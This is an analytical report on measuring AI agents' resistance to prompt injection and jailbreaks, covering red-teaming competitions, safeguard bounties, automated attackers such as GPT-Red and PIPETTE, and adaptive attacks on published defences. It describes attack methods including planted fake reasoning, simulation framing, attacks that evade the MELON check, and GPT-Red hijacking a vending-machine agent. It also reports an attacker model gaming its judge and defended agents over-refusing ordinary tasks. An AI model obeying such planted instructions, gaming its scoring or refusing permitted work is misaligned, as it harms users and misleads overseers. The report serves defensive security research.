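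A failed attack in another scenario shows why both judges are needed. A user asked an agent to buy a bag of coffee, but an attacker had planted a note on the product page telling it to choose a pack of three. The agent bought the single bag. Its reply satisfied the second judge because it contained nothing suspicious, but the first judge correctly recorded that the agent had not done what the attacker wanted.

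| | Agent Red Teaming Challenge | Indirect prompt injection competition |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Nearly 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41, including 4 in a pilot round |
| Chats | 1,797,957 | 271,588 |
| Successes | 62,137 | 8,648 |
| Successes per chat | 3.5% | 3.2% |
| Lowest and highest rate for a model | 1.5% and 6.5% | 0.5% and 8.5% |
| Prizes | $171,800 | $40,000 |

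Agents may not have been equally secure in both competitions, even though the success rates per chat were similar. The second competition had newer models and a stricter definition of success, both of which should lower the rate. But it had no direct attacks, which seem to have been the less successful kind in 2025, and leaving them out should raise the rate.

Participants could try an attack, look at the reply and decide whether to submit it for judging. They submitted 67,634 of their 271,588 chats, and 8,648 succeeded, which is 3.2% of chats but 12.8% of submissions. As at DEF CON 31, the success rate depends on whether chats or submissions count as attempts. Comparing one competition's rate per chat with another's rate per submission could show a fourfold difference even if the two had the same results.

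The requirement to hide the attack also lowers the rates. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest rate, 0.5% of about 12,000 chats. It carried out the harmful action in about 2% of chats, but in roughly three quarters of those its reply failed the second judge, often because it gave the user some sign of what had happened. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate, 8.5%, and carried out the action in about 16% of chats. A warning after the fact helps if the agent has edited a file, but helps much less if it has sent a password to a stranger.

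Even Claude Opus 4.5 failed at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios outside the pilot round, while Gemini 2.5 Pro failed in all 37. Opus may still be vulnerable in the other 24. If participants had spread their attempts evenly, each scenario would have had about 320. By the 3/n rule, 320 unsuccessful attempts cannot rule out a success rate of nearly 1%, even if they were a fair sample of future attacks.

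### Why the successes kept coming

For every model, total successes rose almost in a straight line as participants made more attempts, and Dziemian concludes that more effort always produced more successes, with no sign of a plateau. In Böhme and Falk's study of fuzzing, by contrast, each additional bug took a multiple of the effort needed for the previous one.

Böhme and Falk counted each bug once, while the competition counted every success, including repeated uses of the same trick. A participant who finds a trick that works 5% of the time can make the competition's count rise in a straight line by repeating it. The number of scenarios in which a model has failed cannot keep rising this way, because there were only 37 scenarios.

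For some models, the line even became steeper after 4,000 to 9,000 attempts. On Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1, this happened when participants found templates that worked in many scenarios. The templates were a real discovery, but most of the successes that followed reused them.

To test whether attacks on AI models become scarcer as software bugs do, the organisers would need to group the successful attacks by the kind of weakness they exploited and plot how many kinds participants had found over time. They used a language model to sort the attacks into 27 strategies, but not for this purpose. The most successful strategy, planting fake reasoning that the agent might mistake for its own, worked in 4.3% of attempts. Appeals to emotion worked in 1.6%. Most strategies had success rates between 3% and 4%, and a typical attempt combined four of them, so the strategy is a poor guide to whether an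 attack will work. Success rates varied much more between models, with the highest 17 times the lowest.

### Transfer from strong models to weak ones

After the competition, the organisers ran 2,679 of the successful attacks against all 13 models and two others. Attacks that had worked on the most resistant models usually worked on the rest. The 44 of these that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models, depending on the model. Attacks rarely transferred in the opposite direction. None of the 276 that had worked on Qwen3 VL 235B, an open-weight model, worked on Opus, and about 1% worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

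Zou and colleagues had seen the same pattern in 2025. One explanation is that attacks on well-defended models exploit something that nearly all language models share, such as the way developers train them to follow instructions, while attacks on weaker models rely on cruder tricks. CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards, also suggests in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that the widely successful attacks may exploit such shared weaknesses.

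The choice of scenarios may also explain part of the pattern. All 44 attacks on Opus came from the few scenarios in which it failed, and those scenarios may be easier to attack on every model. The attacks on Qwen came from a wider range, including scenarios in which no attack on Opus worked. The organisers could separate the two explanations by comparing attacks from different models within the same scenario.

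Either way, a developer with a weaker model has reason to worry when somebody successfully attacks a stronger one. Developers should also be careful about testing a strong model with attacks that people found on a cheap or open one. Such attacks rarely work on stronger models, so their failure would show little about how well the model resists other attacks.

Many attacks failed when the organisers reran them on the model they had beaten. At least half worked again on the Claude and GPT models, but the share was lower for some other models. During the competition, the organisers ran each attack only once against a model, so some successes were lucky. An attack that works half the time is still dangerous because an attacker can send it twice. But a list of attacks that each worked once makes them look more reliable than they are, and the organisers acknowledge that running each attack several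 times would have given steadier results.

### A few people found the attacks that worked most widely

The 50 most active participants, about a ninth of the total, accounted for roughly 88% of the chats, submissions and successes. The organisers also found five groups of nearly identical attacks that worked in at least three scenarios. Four of the groups each came entirely from a single person.

The largest group contained 63 attacks, all written by one person, that worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. They presented the conversation as a simulation with a control panel, which led the models to treat the attacker's text as instructions from the system's operator. If that person had not taken part, the results might have been much more reassuring for half of the scenarios. But someone else might have found the same idea, as nine people did with the attacks in the fifth group.

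This makes the number of participants a poor measure of how thorough a competition was. Adding 400 casual participants may matter less than keeping one who is unusually good. It also means the published margins of error are too narrow. For agents using software tools, for example, the organisers give a success rate of 4.82% with a 95% range of 4.68% to 4.96%. That range would be right if every attempt were independent, but a few people made most of the attempts and often reused attacks that had worked.

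### What the attackers could see

Participants saw the whole conversation, including the user's request, and knew which action they had to cause. Someone who plants instructions on a real web page usually does not know who will read it, what the user has asked for or which tools the agent has. The organisers also removed some defences by asking companies to switch off the filters that normally surround some of the models and by turning off extended reasoning for most models. Other researchers have used a competition to attack published defences.

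The organisers' rates may understate how vulnerable the models were to a single planted message, although the organisers describe them as an upper bound. Participants had more information than most real attackers, which raises the rates, but the averages also include beginners' mistakes and abandoned experiments, which lower them. A skilled attacker or an automated one can do much better than the average. OpenAI's automated attacker later succeeded in 84% of scenarios against GPT-5.1 in a copy of the arena, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026).

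The competition's success rates also don't measure how often agents will encounter attacks. Dziemian warns that an agent may process thousands of outside inputs a day, so even a 0.5% success rate is a serious problem, but that rate applies only to inputs that contain an attack.

The competition proved that every tested model had exploitable weaknesses. Its results also support a rough ranking, because participants did not know which model they were attacking and models with higher attack success rates had not attracted noticeably more attackers. Claude models were the most resistant, both in the competition and when the organisers reran the selected attacks. The ranking of the least resistant models was less stable. Gemini 2.5 Pro had by far the highest attack success rate in the competition, largely because of scenarios where it operated a computer through the screen. In the rerun, it failed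 45% of the time, compared with 53% for Qwen and 51% for Amazon's Nova Premier.

A model's general ability was a poor predictor of its security. Gemini 2.5 Pro and a version of Kimi K2 scored similarly on a difficult science test, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Across all 13 models, the correlation between science scores and attack success rates was weak enough to be due to chance.

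The organisers had a stake in the results. Gray Swan sells protection against these attacks, and Anthropic, whose models did best, proposed the competition and made suggestions about its design. Hiding the models' names made it harder for participants to favour one company, but the choice of scenarios could still have favoured one. Government institutes in Britain and the United States received the full data and can check the results. The public received the scenarios, the judging system and only 95 attacks, all of which worked on Qwen but not on any of the closed models.

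### Scores on the new benchmark

A selection of these attacks became the IPI benchmark, which replaced the worn-out ART benchmark in Anthropic's system cards. TechFeed reports that the version from July 2026 has 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reproduces Anthropic's figures for the chance that an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts:

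| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 20.8% |

In September, Anthropic described Claude Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model yet on this benchmark.

The gap between Anthropic's models and the others is large, and the competition had already found Claude models to be the most resistant. But Anthropic helped create the benchmark and may have paid more attention than its rivals to this type of attack. Developers received the successful attacks on their own models and on open-weight ones, and could train on them. Gray Swan withheld the rest so that the benchmark would remain a fair test. That is an improvement on 2025, when sponsors received everything, although the withheld attacks may still resemble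 those that developers have seen.

Gray Swan now also publishes results itself. In December 2026 it launched a public tracker of model risks, including indirect prompt injection. Gray Swan (2026) says it pays for these tests and decides what to publish. The company had planned to update the benchmark every quarter with attacks from new competitions.

### Bounties for breaking safeguards

Gray Swan's competitions paid for many successful attacks across many models. Some developers instead offer a large reward for succeeding at one very difficult attack on a particular safeguard.

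Anthropic ran a private bounty to test an early version of its constitutional classifiers, separate models that screen a chatbot's inputs and outputs for dangerous content, mainly about weapons. It offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that got detailed answers to all ten of its forbidden questions. Over two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours trying, and none succeeded. However, this version also refused too many harmless requests to be practical.

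In February 2025 Anthropic opened a revised version to the public for a week, with eight questions of increasing difficulty. The 339 participants spent an estimated 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats. Four got through all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid the winners $55,000 in total.

The two results are compatible even if both versions were equally strong. If such attackers find a universal jailbreak once every 3,700 hours on average, there is a 44% chance that they will find none in 3,000 hours.

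OpenAI has run similar bounties for biology. In 2025, it offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that got ChatGPT Agent to answer all ten of the company's questions about biological and chemical risks, and $10,000 to the first team that got all ten answered using several jailbreaks. OpenAI chose the participants and required them to sign non-disclosure agreements, so outsiders depend on the company to learn how many people tried and how close they came.

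If a competition rewards only complete success, partial successes can also go unreported. Someone who gets seven answers out of ten may have found a serious weakness but can't claim the main prize. Developers can avoid losing such findings by paying smaller amounts for them, as the organisers at DEF CON did in 2024 with $50 awards for single prompts.

### The 2026 competition and the supply of attackers

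On October 20, 2026, Gray Swan relaunched the Arena with its largest competition so far, Indirect Prompt Injection Black. The competition offered $300,000 from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI, with new scenarios each week until November 2, according to Kahn's *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (2026). Gray Swan had not published the results by the start of December.

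Matt Fredrikson, the company's chief executive, told Kahn that fewer people are now both able and willing to attack the leading models. In the first competition, participants beat some open models within minutes, and clever participants could usually beat even the best-defended models within about a day. The top participant on the original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne. Attacking an agent now often requires setting up a complicated environment and hiding instructions in a website or image, which takes more technical skill.

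Zico Kolter, a co-founder of Gray Swan, said in Forbes BiH's *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini* that agents now look for prompt injections and try to defeat them.

Membership figures do not show this decline. Fredrikson says the Arena's online community grew to about 15,000 and has not shrunk, though keeping people involved has taken a lot of work. In December, the company reported more than 23,000 members. Most of them probably cannot beat a leading model. To train more people who can, the new Arena has permanent exercises for beginners, certificates, and a way for the best participants to join paid testing. Fredrikson thinks an undergraduate without a technical background could become fairly competent without years of experience.

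The prize money may be too low to keep skilled people. Kameron Bettridge, a security engineer at a games company and one of five people who tied for first place in 2025, earned about $10,000 from more than 1,000 challenges in nearly a year. Forbes BiH notes that this is not much for a well-paid software engineer, and he started mainly for fun. Gray Swan has since hired him part-time. The 2025 prize fund came to less than $3 per successful attack, excluding the cost of the platform, models and judges. A criminal who can use a working attack to empty bank accounts has a much stronger incentive.

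A shrinking pool would also make future results harder to interpret. If participants in the next competition beat the models less often, the models may have improved, or the best attackers may have stayed away. Organisers could help tell which by including an older model for which they already know the attack success rate. If participants also did worse than before against the old model, the new group would probably be less skilled.

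## Automated attackers, and how they compare with people

Prize competitions depend on a small number of skilled people, who may find better-paid work elsewhere. An automated attacker is a program that writes an attack, runs it and uses the result to write a better one, and it can do this thousands of times overnight. Google DeepMind published an early version in 2022, and developers now also use such programs to attack agents that can send email and spend money.

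### The attack loop

Suppose a calendar assistant answers questions about meetings, and an attacker wants it to email a stranger. The attacker can write a meeting's description, which the assistant will read. An automated attacker proposes a description that contains hidden instructions, runs the assistant on a test calendar, and scores the result. It then updates its approach, for example by keeping the descriptions that came closest and having a language model rewrite them. It repeats this until an attack succeeds or the budget runs out.

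*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes most adaptive attacks on language models as versions of this loop. Human attackers follow it too, by trying something, reading the reply and adjusting. Scoring is probably the hardest step to design. If the score shows only whether the assistant sent the email, a near miss gets the same score as a hopeless attempt, and the search becomes little better than guessing. Nasr and colleagues therefore had a second language model rate each attempt from 1 to 10.

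### Three ways to improve an attack

Search methods change the text of an attack without changing the attacking program. One widely used search, Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), writes several variations of an attack, drops the least promising and branches again from the rest. A search needs only the target's replies, so it works on commercial models that outsiders can reach only through a programming interface. It can also be quick. Nasr and colleagues' search needed a median of 13 queries against Gemini 2.5 Pro without added defences, and 58 against GPT-5 Mini, in the scenarios where it succeeded. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) reports that its automated attacker typically needed two to five rounds in a simulated system for managing customer records.

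Reinforcement learning changes the attacking model itself. The model writes many attacks and receives a reward for each success, and a training algorithm adjusts it to write more like the successful ones. Nasr and colleagues gave their attacking model five rounds to improve each attack, and ran 32 such sessions for every test case. Training takes a lot of compute, but the trained attacker needs little to write attacks for new tasks. It can learn from the target's replies alone, although Nasr and colleagues also used the probabilities that the target assigned to particular words, which an outsider may not be able to see.

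Gradient methods need the model's internal numbers. They calculate which changes to the prompt would most increase the chance of a forbidden answer, make the best one and repeat. This works well on images, where a pixel can become slightly brighter, but less well on text, because there is nothing halfway between two words. One well-known method uses 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512 each) to find a string of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words). Nasr and colleagues consider current gradient attacks unreliable and used them on only one of the 12 defences they tested. A developer can run these attacks on its own model, but a criminal would have to run them on an open-weight model and hope that the resulting prompt also works on the developer's.

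Better access can also help an ordinary search. After a failed attack, most programs use a separate model to read a record of the attempt and work out why it failed. Kang, Rawls and colleagues (2026), in *The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer*, instead asked the agent under attack to explain the failure. The share of tasks on which an attack eventually succeeded rose from 57.3% to 63.2%. When the researchers deleted the agent's reasoning before asking for the explanation, the success rate fell by 6 to 17 percentage points, depending on the model and the type of attack.

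The agent was much worse at writing the next attack. When it had to do both jobs, success fell to 46.2%, and it refused to cooperate at some point in 47.8% of tasks, up from 13.9%. Refusals don't account for the whole drop. In one set-up with GPT-5.1, the agent refused in under 4% of tasks, yet success with direct attacks fell from 85.5% to 60.6%. Kang and colleagues suspect the model wrote weaker attacks than its own diagnosis called for, but they don't claim to know why. Defenders also have an advantage over criminals, because a developer can question its own agent after every failed attack and read its reasoning, which an outsider who plants text on a web page cannot do.

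### Why attackers collapse onto one trick

Automated attackers tend to find one trick that works and use it repeatedly. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) says they commonly fail by repeating known strategies or by producing novel attacks that do not work.

In reinforcement learning, the collapse follows from how the reward works. A common algorithm has the attacker write a group of attacks on the same task, then compares each result with the group's average. Suppose two attacks out of eight succeed, and each success counts as 1. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success scores (1 − 0.25)/0.43, or about 1.7, and each failure about −0.6. The algorithm makes the two successful attacks more likely and the other six less likely. A successful attack scores the same whether it uses a new trick or one that has worked 1,000 times before. Once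 all eight succeed, every attack equals the average and scores zero, so nothing pushes the attacker to try anything else.

Developers can add a reward for variety, but the attacker can satisfy a crude measure of variety without changing its method. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined two attackers trained by reinforcement learning, RL-Hammer and PISmith. RL-Hammer's developers tried rewarding attacks that differed in wording, but reported that the attacker earned these rewards by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text in front of the same trick. PISmith's training encourages varied word choices, but does so less once attacks start to succeed.

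He and colleagues measured the variety of methods instead of wording. A language model describes how each successful attack works, leaving out details such as names and account numbers. An algorithm then condenses thousands of descriptions into a short list of basic techniques. One is to pretend that the user's task is already finished, and another is to disguise the attacker's request as an item on a to-do list. For each new attack, a grader estimates how fully the known techniques explain it, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the attack succeeds, the attacker earns an extra reward of 1 minus this score. A rewording of an old trick might earn 0.1 and a new trick 0.8. A failed attack earns nothing extra, so the attacker gains nothing by writing original nonsense. The program updates the list during training, because otherwise the attacker could keep earning the extra reward by repeating one new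 trick.

To check for collapse, the researchers tested how well the techniques each attacker discovered could explain a separate set of attacks. RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20 with one target model and 0.35 with another. PISmith's scores stopped rising early. PIPETTE's attacker eventually reached about 0.60 and 0.77. Language models wrote the descriptions and graded them, so the exact scores are somewhat uncertain, but the differences are large.

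A search program can preserve variety more simply. Nasr and colleagues' program sorts its attacks into a grid by length and by how much they differ from others, and keeps the best in each cell. Long attacks therefore don't compete with short ones, and a promising but unusual attack can survive long enough to be improved. The grid still measures only surface features, and Nasr and colleagues noticed no completely new strategy when they looked through the results.

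This matters most when a developer uses the attacks to train a model. Against a small model, Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded at least once on 69% of its practice tasks and RL-Hammer on 33%. PISmith also collected more working attacks, 7,132 compared with 4,282. He and colleagues then trained one copy of Qwen on each collection and attacked both copies with three methods not used in the training. At worst, the copy trained on PISmith's attacks failed on 19 of 40 tasks, and the copy trained on RL-Hammer's failed on 11.

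Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) points out that this was a small test on tasks chosen because simple attacks had already beaten the unprotected model. When the researchers repeated the comparison in three other settings, PISmith's collection gave the weaker defence in two, but the differences in all three were only one or two tasks out of 40 and could easily be chance. The experiment shows that a larger collection doesn't necessarily give a stronger defence, but it is weaker evidence that PISmith's collection is generally worse.

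Agents trained with the full PIPETTE method failed on at most 10% of the same 40 tasks, even when attackers had about 250 tries per task. PIPETTE also changes how the agent learns from the attacks, so this result alone does not show how much of the improvement came from the variety of attacks. As in the prize competitions, thousands of successful attacks may exploit only a handful of weaknesses.

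### How a faulty judge inflates results

A judge's occasional mistakes matter little over ten conversations, but an automated attacker may send it hundreds of attempts at the same goal. Suppose the judge wrongly counts 1% of failed attacks as successes, and its mistakes are independent. After 800 failed attempts, the chance of at least one false success is 1 − 0.99⁸⁰⁰, or more than 99.9%. Even with an error rate of 0.1%, the chance is 55%, so a system that no attack can break would still appear to fail on more than half of the goals tested.

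Real attackers can do worse, because they learn from the judge. If the judge rewards an attempt by mistake, the attacker will look for similar ones, which researchers call reward hacking. In one of Nasr and colleagues' experiments, the attacker had to make a model print a particular phrase. It learned to repeat the phrase many times, because language models tend to continue a repeated pattern. This raised the score but revealed little about the defence under test. The researchers checked all their attacks by hand to make sure that none had simply exploited the scoring.

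The judge that guides the attacker and the judge that decides the final result have different effects. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) kept the attacker the same and changed only the guiding judge. Over 25 attempts, the success rate hardly changed. A better judge helped only when the attacker had to choose its single best attempt. A developer can therefore save money on the guiding judge, but needs a separate, accurate judge to decide the final result.

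For agents, the final judge is often a program that checks what the agent did, as in Gray Swan's competitions, DTap, and the work of Kang and colleagues. Even these programs can be wrong. In a competition Nasr and colleagues ran with human participants, the automatic check sometimes failed, and human judges had to settle appeals.

### Automated attackers inside the laboratories

OpenAI has published the most detailed recent account of a developer's own automated attacker. It used reinforcement learning to train its most advanced language models to find prompt injections against its Atlas browser, so that the attacker would improve whenever the underlying models did. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a much larger-scale successor, trained with about as much computing power as some of the company's largest post-training runs. Post-training is the stage in which developers turn a general language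 model into a product.

GPT-Red learned through self-play, attacking a varied group of defending models that were learning at the same time. It earned a reward when an attack succeeded, and the defenders earned one when they resisted and also completed the user's task. As the defenders improved, old attacks stopped working and GPT-Red had to find new ones. *Chasing Moving Targets* (2025) argues for training both sides together, because an attacker and a defender that train separately tend to exploit each other's particular flaws and do worse against anyone else. It proposes a method in which a single model alternates between the two roles.

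By the end of training, GPT-Red could break nearly every model OpenAI tried, up to and including GPT-5.5. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, as it had done with earlier versions of GPT-Red since GPT-5.3. The resulting model, GPT-5.6 Sol, fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. One type of attack, planting fake reasoning, worked on GPT-5.1 more than 95% of the time and now works less than 10% of the time.

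OpenAI credits an early version of GPT-Red with discovering the fake-reasoning attack. People also found a similar attack, planted reasoning, which was the most successful strategy in Gray Swan's indirect prompt injection competition. It is unclear whether GPT-Red or people used the idea first.

The 0.05% figure shows that GPT-5.6 Sol resists the attacker whose attacks helped to train it, but is weaker evidence that it resists others. Anthropic reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did barely better than GPT-5.5 on Gray Swan's benchmark. The two results may be compatible, because the benchmark contains only indirect injections and OpenAI's figure is for direct ones. OpenAI also reports accuracy above 97% on several of its own tests of indirect injection. But a customer who saw only OpenAI's numbers would expect a much larger difference between the two models than there was on Gray Swan's benchmark.

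GPT-Red also attacked complete products. Andon Labs had built an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red received a description of the system and practised on a close simulation, where it could see the agent's actions. It then attacked the real machine, where it cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, had the agent order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancelled another customer's order. OpenAI disclosed the vulnerabilities, and new safeguards were in testing when it published the account. In another test, GPT-Red attacked a coding agent in ten scenarios involving data theft. It succeeded in more of them than GPT-5.5 with instructions to act as an attacker, and used fewer tokens, so the special training had helped.

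OpenAI keeps GPT-Red inside the company and still uses human testers. According to gmagazine's *OpenAI Details GPT-Red*, the company acknowledges that people are needed for attacks that use images or develop over several turns. Other developers also use automated attackers. Nasr and colleagues cite Google's work on defending Gemini as an example of search with a language model, and Microsoft's red team has a tool called PyRIT.

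Training an agent to resist attacks can make it worse at ordinary tasks. An agent can avoid every injection by stopping whenever a document looks suspicious, but then it won't finish the user's task. When He and colleagues trained a small Llama model to copy correct actions in the presence of RL-Hammer's attacks, the share of ordinary tasks it completed fell from 40% to 15%. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's normal abilities did not suffer. A developer that publishes a lower attack success rate should also publish the completion rate on ordinary tasks.

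### Fixed attacks against adaptive ones

Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences using attacks that adapted to each defence. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

Some defences add instructions, for example by repeating the user's request after any outside text. Others train the model on known attacks. For one of these, MetaSecAlign, the reported success rate of fixed attacks was 2%, but the adaptive search reached 96%. A third group puts a separate filter in front of the model. The last group relies on a secret. A defence called MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless request to summarise what it has read. If the agent takes the same action both times, the action probably came from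 the outside text, not the user. An attacker who knows this can write instructions that apply only when the agent is not summarising. On one model, this knowledge raised the attack success rate from 76% to 95%.

Nasr and colleagues ran the search on 80 pairs of a user task and an attacker's task from AgentDojo, a public collection of simulated tasks for agents, with up to 800 queries per pair. An attack counted as successful if the agent carried out the attacker's task at least once. The fixed attack was a standard template from AgentDojo.

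| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro: fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro: adaptive search | GPT-5 Mini: fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini: adaptive search | Ordinary tasks Gemini completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting (marks which text to trust) | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% | 75% |
| Repeating the user's request | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI filter | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% | 39% |
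| PIGuard filter | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% | 39% |
| PromptGuard filter | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor filter | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% | 58% |

The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence. A company that tested any of these products this way would see a perfect score and might credit the product, even though the adaptive search still succeeded in about half of the cases or more. The Protect AI figures exclude some goals that were impossible with that filter, so they are not exactly comparable with the others.

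Some defences helped. PIGuard reduced the adaptive success rate on Gemini from 100% to 71%, but the agent then completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks. Nasr and colleagues think filters are still useful against unsophisticated attackers. Their search used each filter's confidence that a text was dangerous, which many real criminals could not access. They deliberately assumed a well-informed attacker with plenty of computing power, as is usual in computer security. The results therefore show that these defences can fail, but not how often customers will be attacked.

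### People against the search program

The same study included a competition in which more than 500 people attacked agents for $20,000 in prizes. They did not know which model they were attacking or whether it had a defence, but they could watch what the agent did. Participants succeeded in every scenario, while the fixed attack succeeded in none.

An appendix compares people with the adaptive search on 29 scenarios that both had attempted. Together, the participants beat all 29, while the search beat 20 (69%) with up to 800 queries per scenario. The comparison sets hundreds of people against a single run of one program. Usually fewer than 500 people tried any one scenario, but each of them started afresh, while the search could spend all its queries on an unpromising idea. Nasr and colleagues expect that several independent runs would have done considerably better. If, for illustration,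 each run had an independent 30% chance of beating each scenario the search missed, ten runs would beat about 97% of those scenarios. The researchers did not measure the actual chance.

Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. The search was therefore roughly as good as a strong individual and weaker than the whole group. This comparison is rough because people put more effort into some scenarios than others. People used fewer queries overall, and the best participant used as few as 50.

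The collective score of 100% also doesn't show how rare success could be. For GPT-5 behind the Protect AI filter, the share of human submissions that succeeded rounds to 0.0%. In other cases, the success rate per submission was higher with a defence than without one. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, it was 9.3% without PromptGuard and 23.8% with it. The competition gave more points for shorter attacks, so people who had already succeeded kept submitting variations, and a few of them could raise the rate. The filter itself is unlikely to have helped the attackers. The useful results are whether anyone succeeded and how many queries it took.

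### Automation by choice

In a much larger dataset, automation seems to have the advantage. In *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025) analysed 214,271 attack attempts on Crucible, a free website where people try to extract hidden text from AI systems or get round their rules. Over 400 days, 1,674 people attempted 30 challenges. People solved a challenge 69.5% of the time when they used automation on it, and 47.6% of the time when they worked only by hand.

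Here, each person's work on one challenge counts as a single attempt, however many messages they sent. Of these attempts, 347 involved automation. Mulla and colleagues describe this as 5.2% of users, but the number fits 5.2% of all attempts. More than half of the 347 were hybrids, in which the person also worked by hand. Hybrid attempts succeeded 63.1% of the time, and fully automated ones 76.9%.

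Participants chose whether to automate their attacks. Someone who can write a program to attack a chatbot probably knows more about security than the average visitor, and has chosen to spend time on the challenge. Casual visitors who sent five messages and left count as manual failures. The classification method strengthens this selection effect, because the researchers automatically labelled sessions with ten or fewer requests as manual and those with more than 1,000 as automated. Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts and manual ones 8.0, so the advantage of automation may come largely from the extra attempts, which take little effort with a program.

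The choice of challenges does not seem to explain the gap. If people working by hand had attempted the same mix of challenges as those who automated, they would have solved about 48%, judging by their success rate on each challenge. This is almost exactly their actual overall rate. The remaining difference must come from the automation, the people who used it or the effort they put in, and the data cannot separate these. An experiment could separate them by randomly assigning people of similar skill to work with or without a program for the same number of hours.

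Successful manual work took a median of 1.5 minutes, compared with 11.6 minutes for automated work. People have little reason to write a program for a puzzle they can solve in two minutes, so the easiest successes are nearly all manual. The medians therefore don't show that people are faster than programs, and Mulla and colleagues acknowledge this bias. Their headline claim that manual work was 5.2 times faster doesn't match these medians, which differ by a factor of nearly eight.

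All the authors worked for Dreadnode, which built and runs Crucible and has a commercial interest in demand for AI red teaming. Outsiders should therefore be careful with the recommendation to automate more, though this interest does not make the data wrong. The individual sessions are more convincing than the averages. One automated session failed 613 times to get a chatbot to reveal a hidden table in a database, then succeeded with a request that misspelled the table's name. A person would probably have given up long before. In another challenge, a person obtained a secret on the twelfth attempt by asking for the answer to a riddle.

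Programs can now do much of this work without a human-written script. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) cites a test of 70 challenges in which the best models solved up to 61% by themselves. On difficult challenges, they were more than 5,000 times as efficient as human operators. This ratio is useful for estimating costs, but it leaves out the 39% of challenges that the best model did not solve.

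### A 2026 comparison: 84% against 13%

OpenAI recently copied the set-up of Gray Swan's indirect prompt injection competition and had GPT-Red attack GPT-5.1, a model from the previous year. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for human red teamers. The scenarios differed from those GPT-Red had trained on.

The result is good evidence that GPT-Red is a strong attacker, but much weaker evidence about the limits of human attackers. OpenAI's announcement does not give the number of people, their experience, or how many attempts each side had. In Gray Swan's own competition, participants beat even the most resistant model in 35% of scenarios. People's 13% success rate against GPT-5.1 probably means that they made a smaller effort than the full competition did, or that OpenAI counted successes differently. GPT-Red had also used an enormous amount of computing power to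 practise on OpenAI's models, whereas the people may have been seeing the target for the first time.

Nasr and colleagues' result from October 2025 and OpenAI's from July 2026 can both be right, because they compared different things. Nasr and colleagues found that hundreds of people outperformed one run of a general-purpose search, while OpenAI found that a specially trained attacker outperformed an unspecified group of people. Automated attackers improved between the two results, but too much else differed to tell by how much.

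Feffer and colleagues found that organisers also give people and programs different instructions. Those for people tend to be long, focus on a particular subject and call on the participants' expertise, while those for programs more often describe harm in general. Programs also often attack a wider range of systems. In many exercises, people and programs therefore have different tasks, and a difference in their success rates may reflect the task as much as the attacker.

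Cost would be a useful common measure. A developer with $50,000 could spend it on a competition or on computing time for automated attackers, and would want to know which finds more kinds of weakness. None of these comparisons shows that, because they count successful attacks or beaten scenarios.

### When the target is more capable than the attacker

To study what happens as models improve, Panfilov and colleagues tested more than 600 pairs of attacking and target models. They used four attack methods that imitate people, such as persuasion and conversations that gradually escalate. The attacker had up to 25 tries at getting the target to comply with each of 50 harmful requests. Models that refuse harmful requests also tend to refuse to act as attackers, so the researchers first removed the refusal training from 22 open-weight models, using about 1,500 harmful examples.

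More capable models were better attackers and usually harder targets. The researchers measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects. The gap between the attacker's and target's scores mattered most. To calculate it, they converted each score p to ln(p/(1 − p)) and subtracted the target's result from the attacker's. For a typical target, the success rate s follows ln(s/(1 − s)) = 1.73 × gap − 0.79. When the two models are equally capable, the gap is zero and the attacker succeeds on about 31% of requests.

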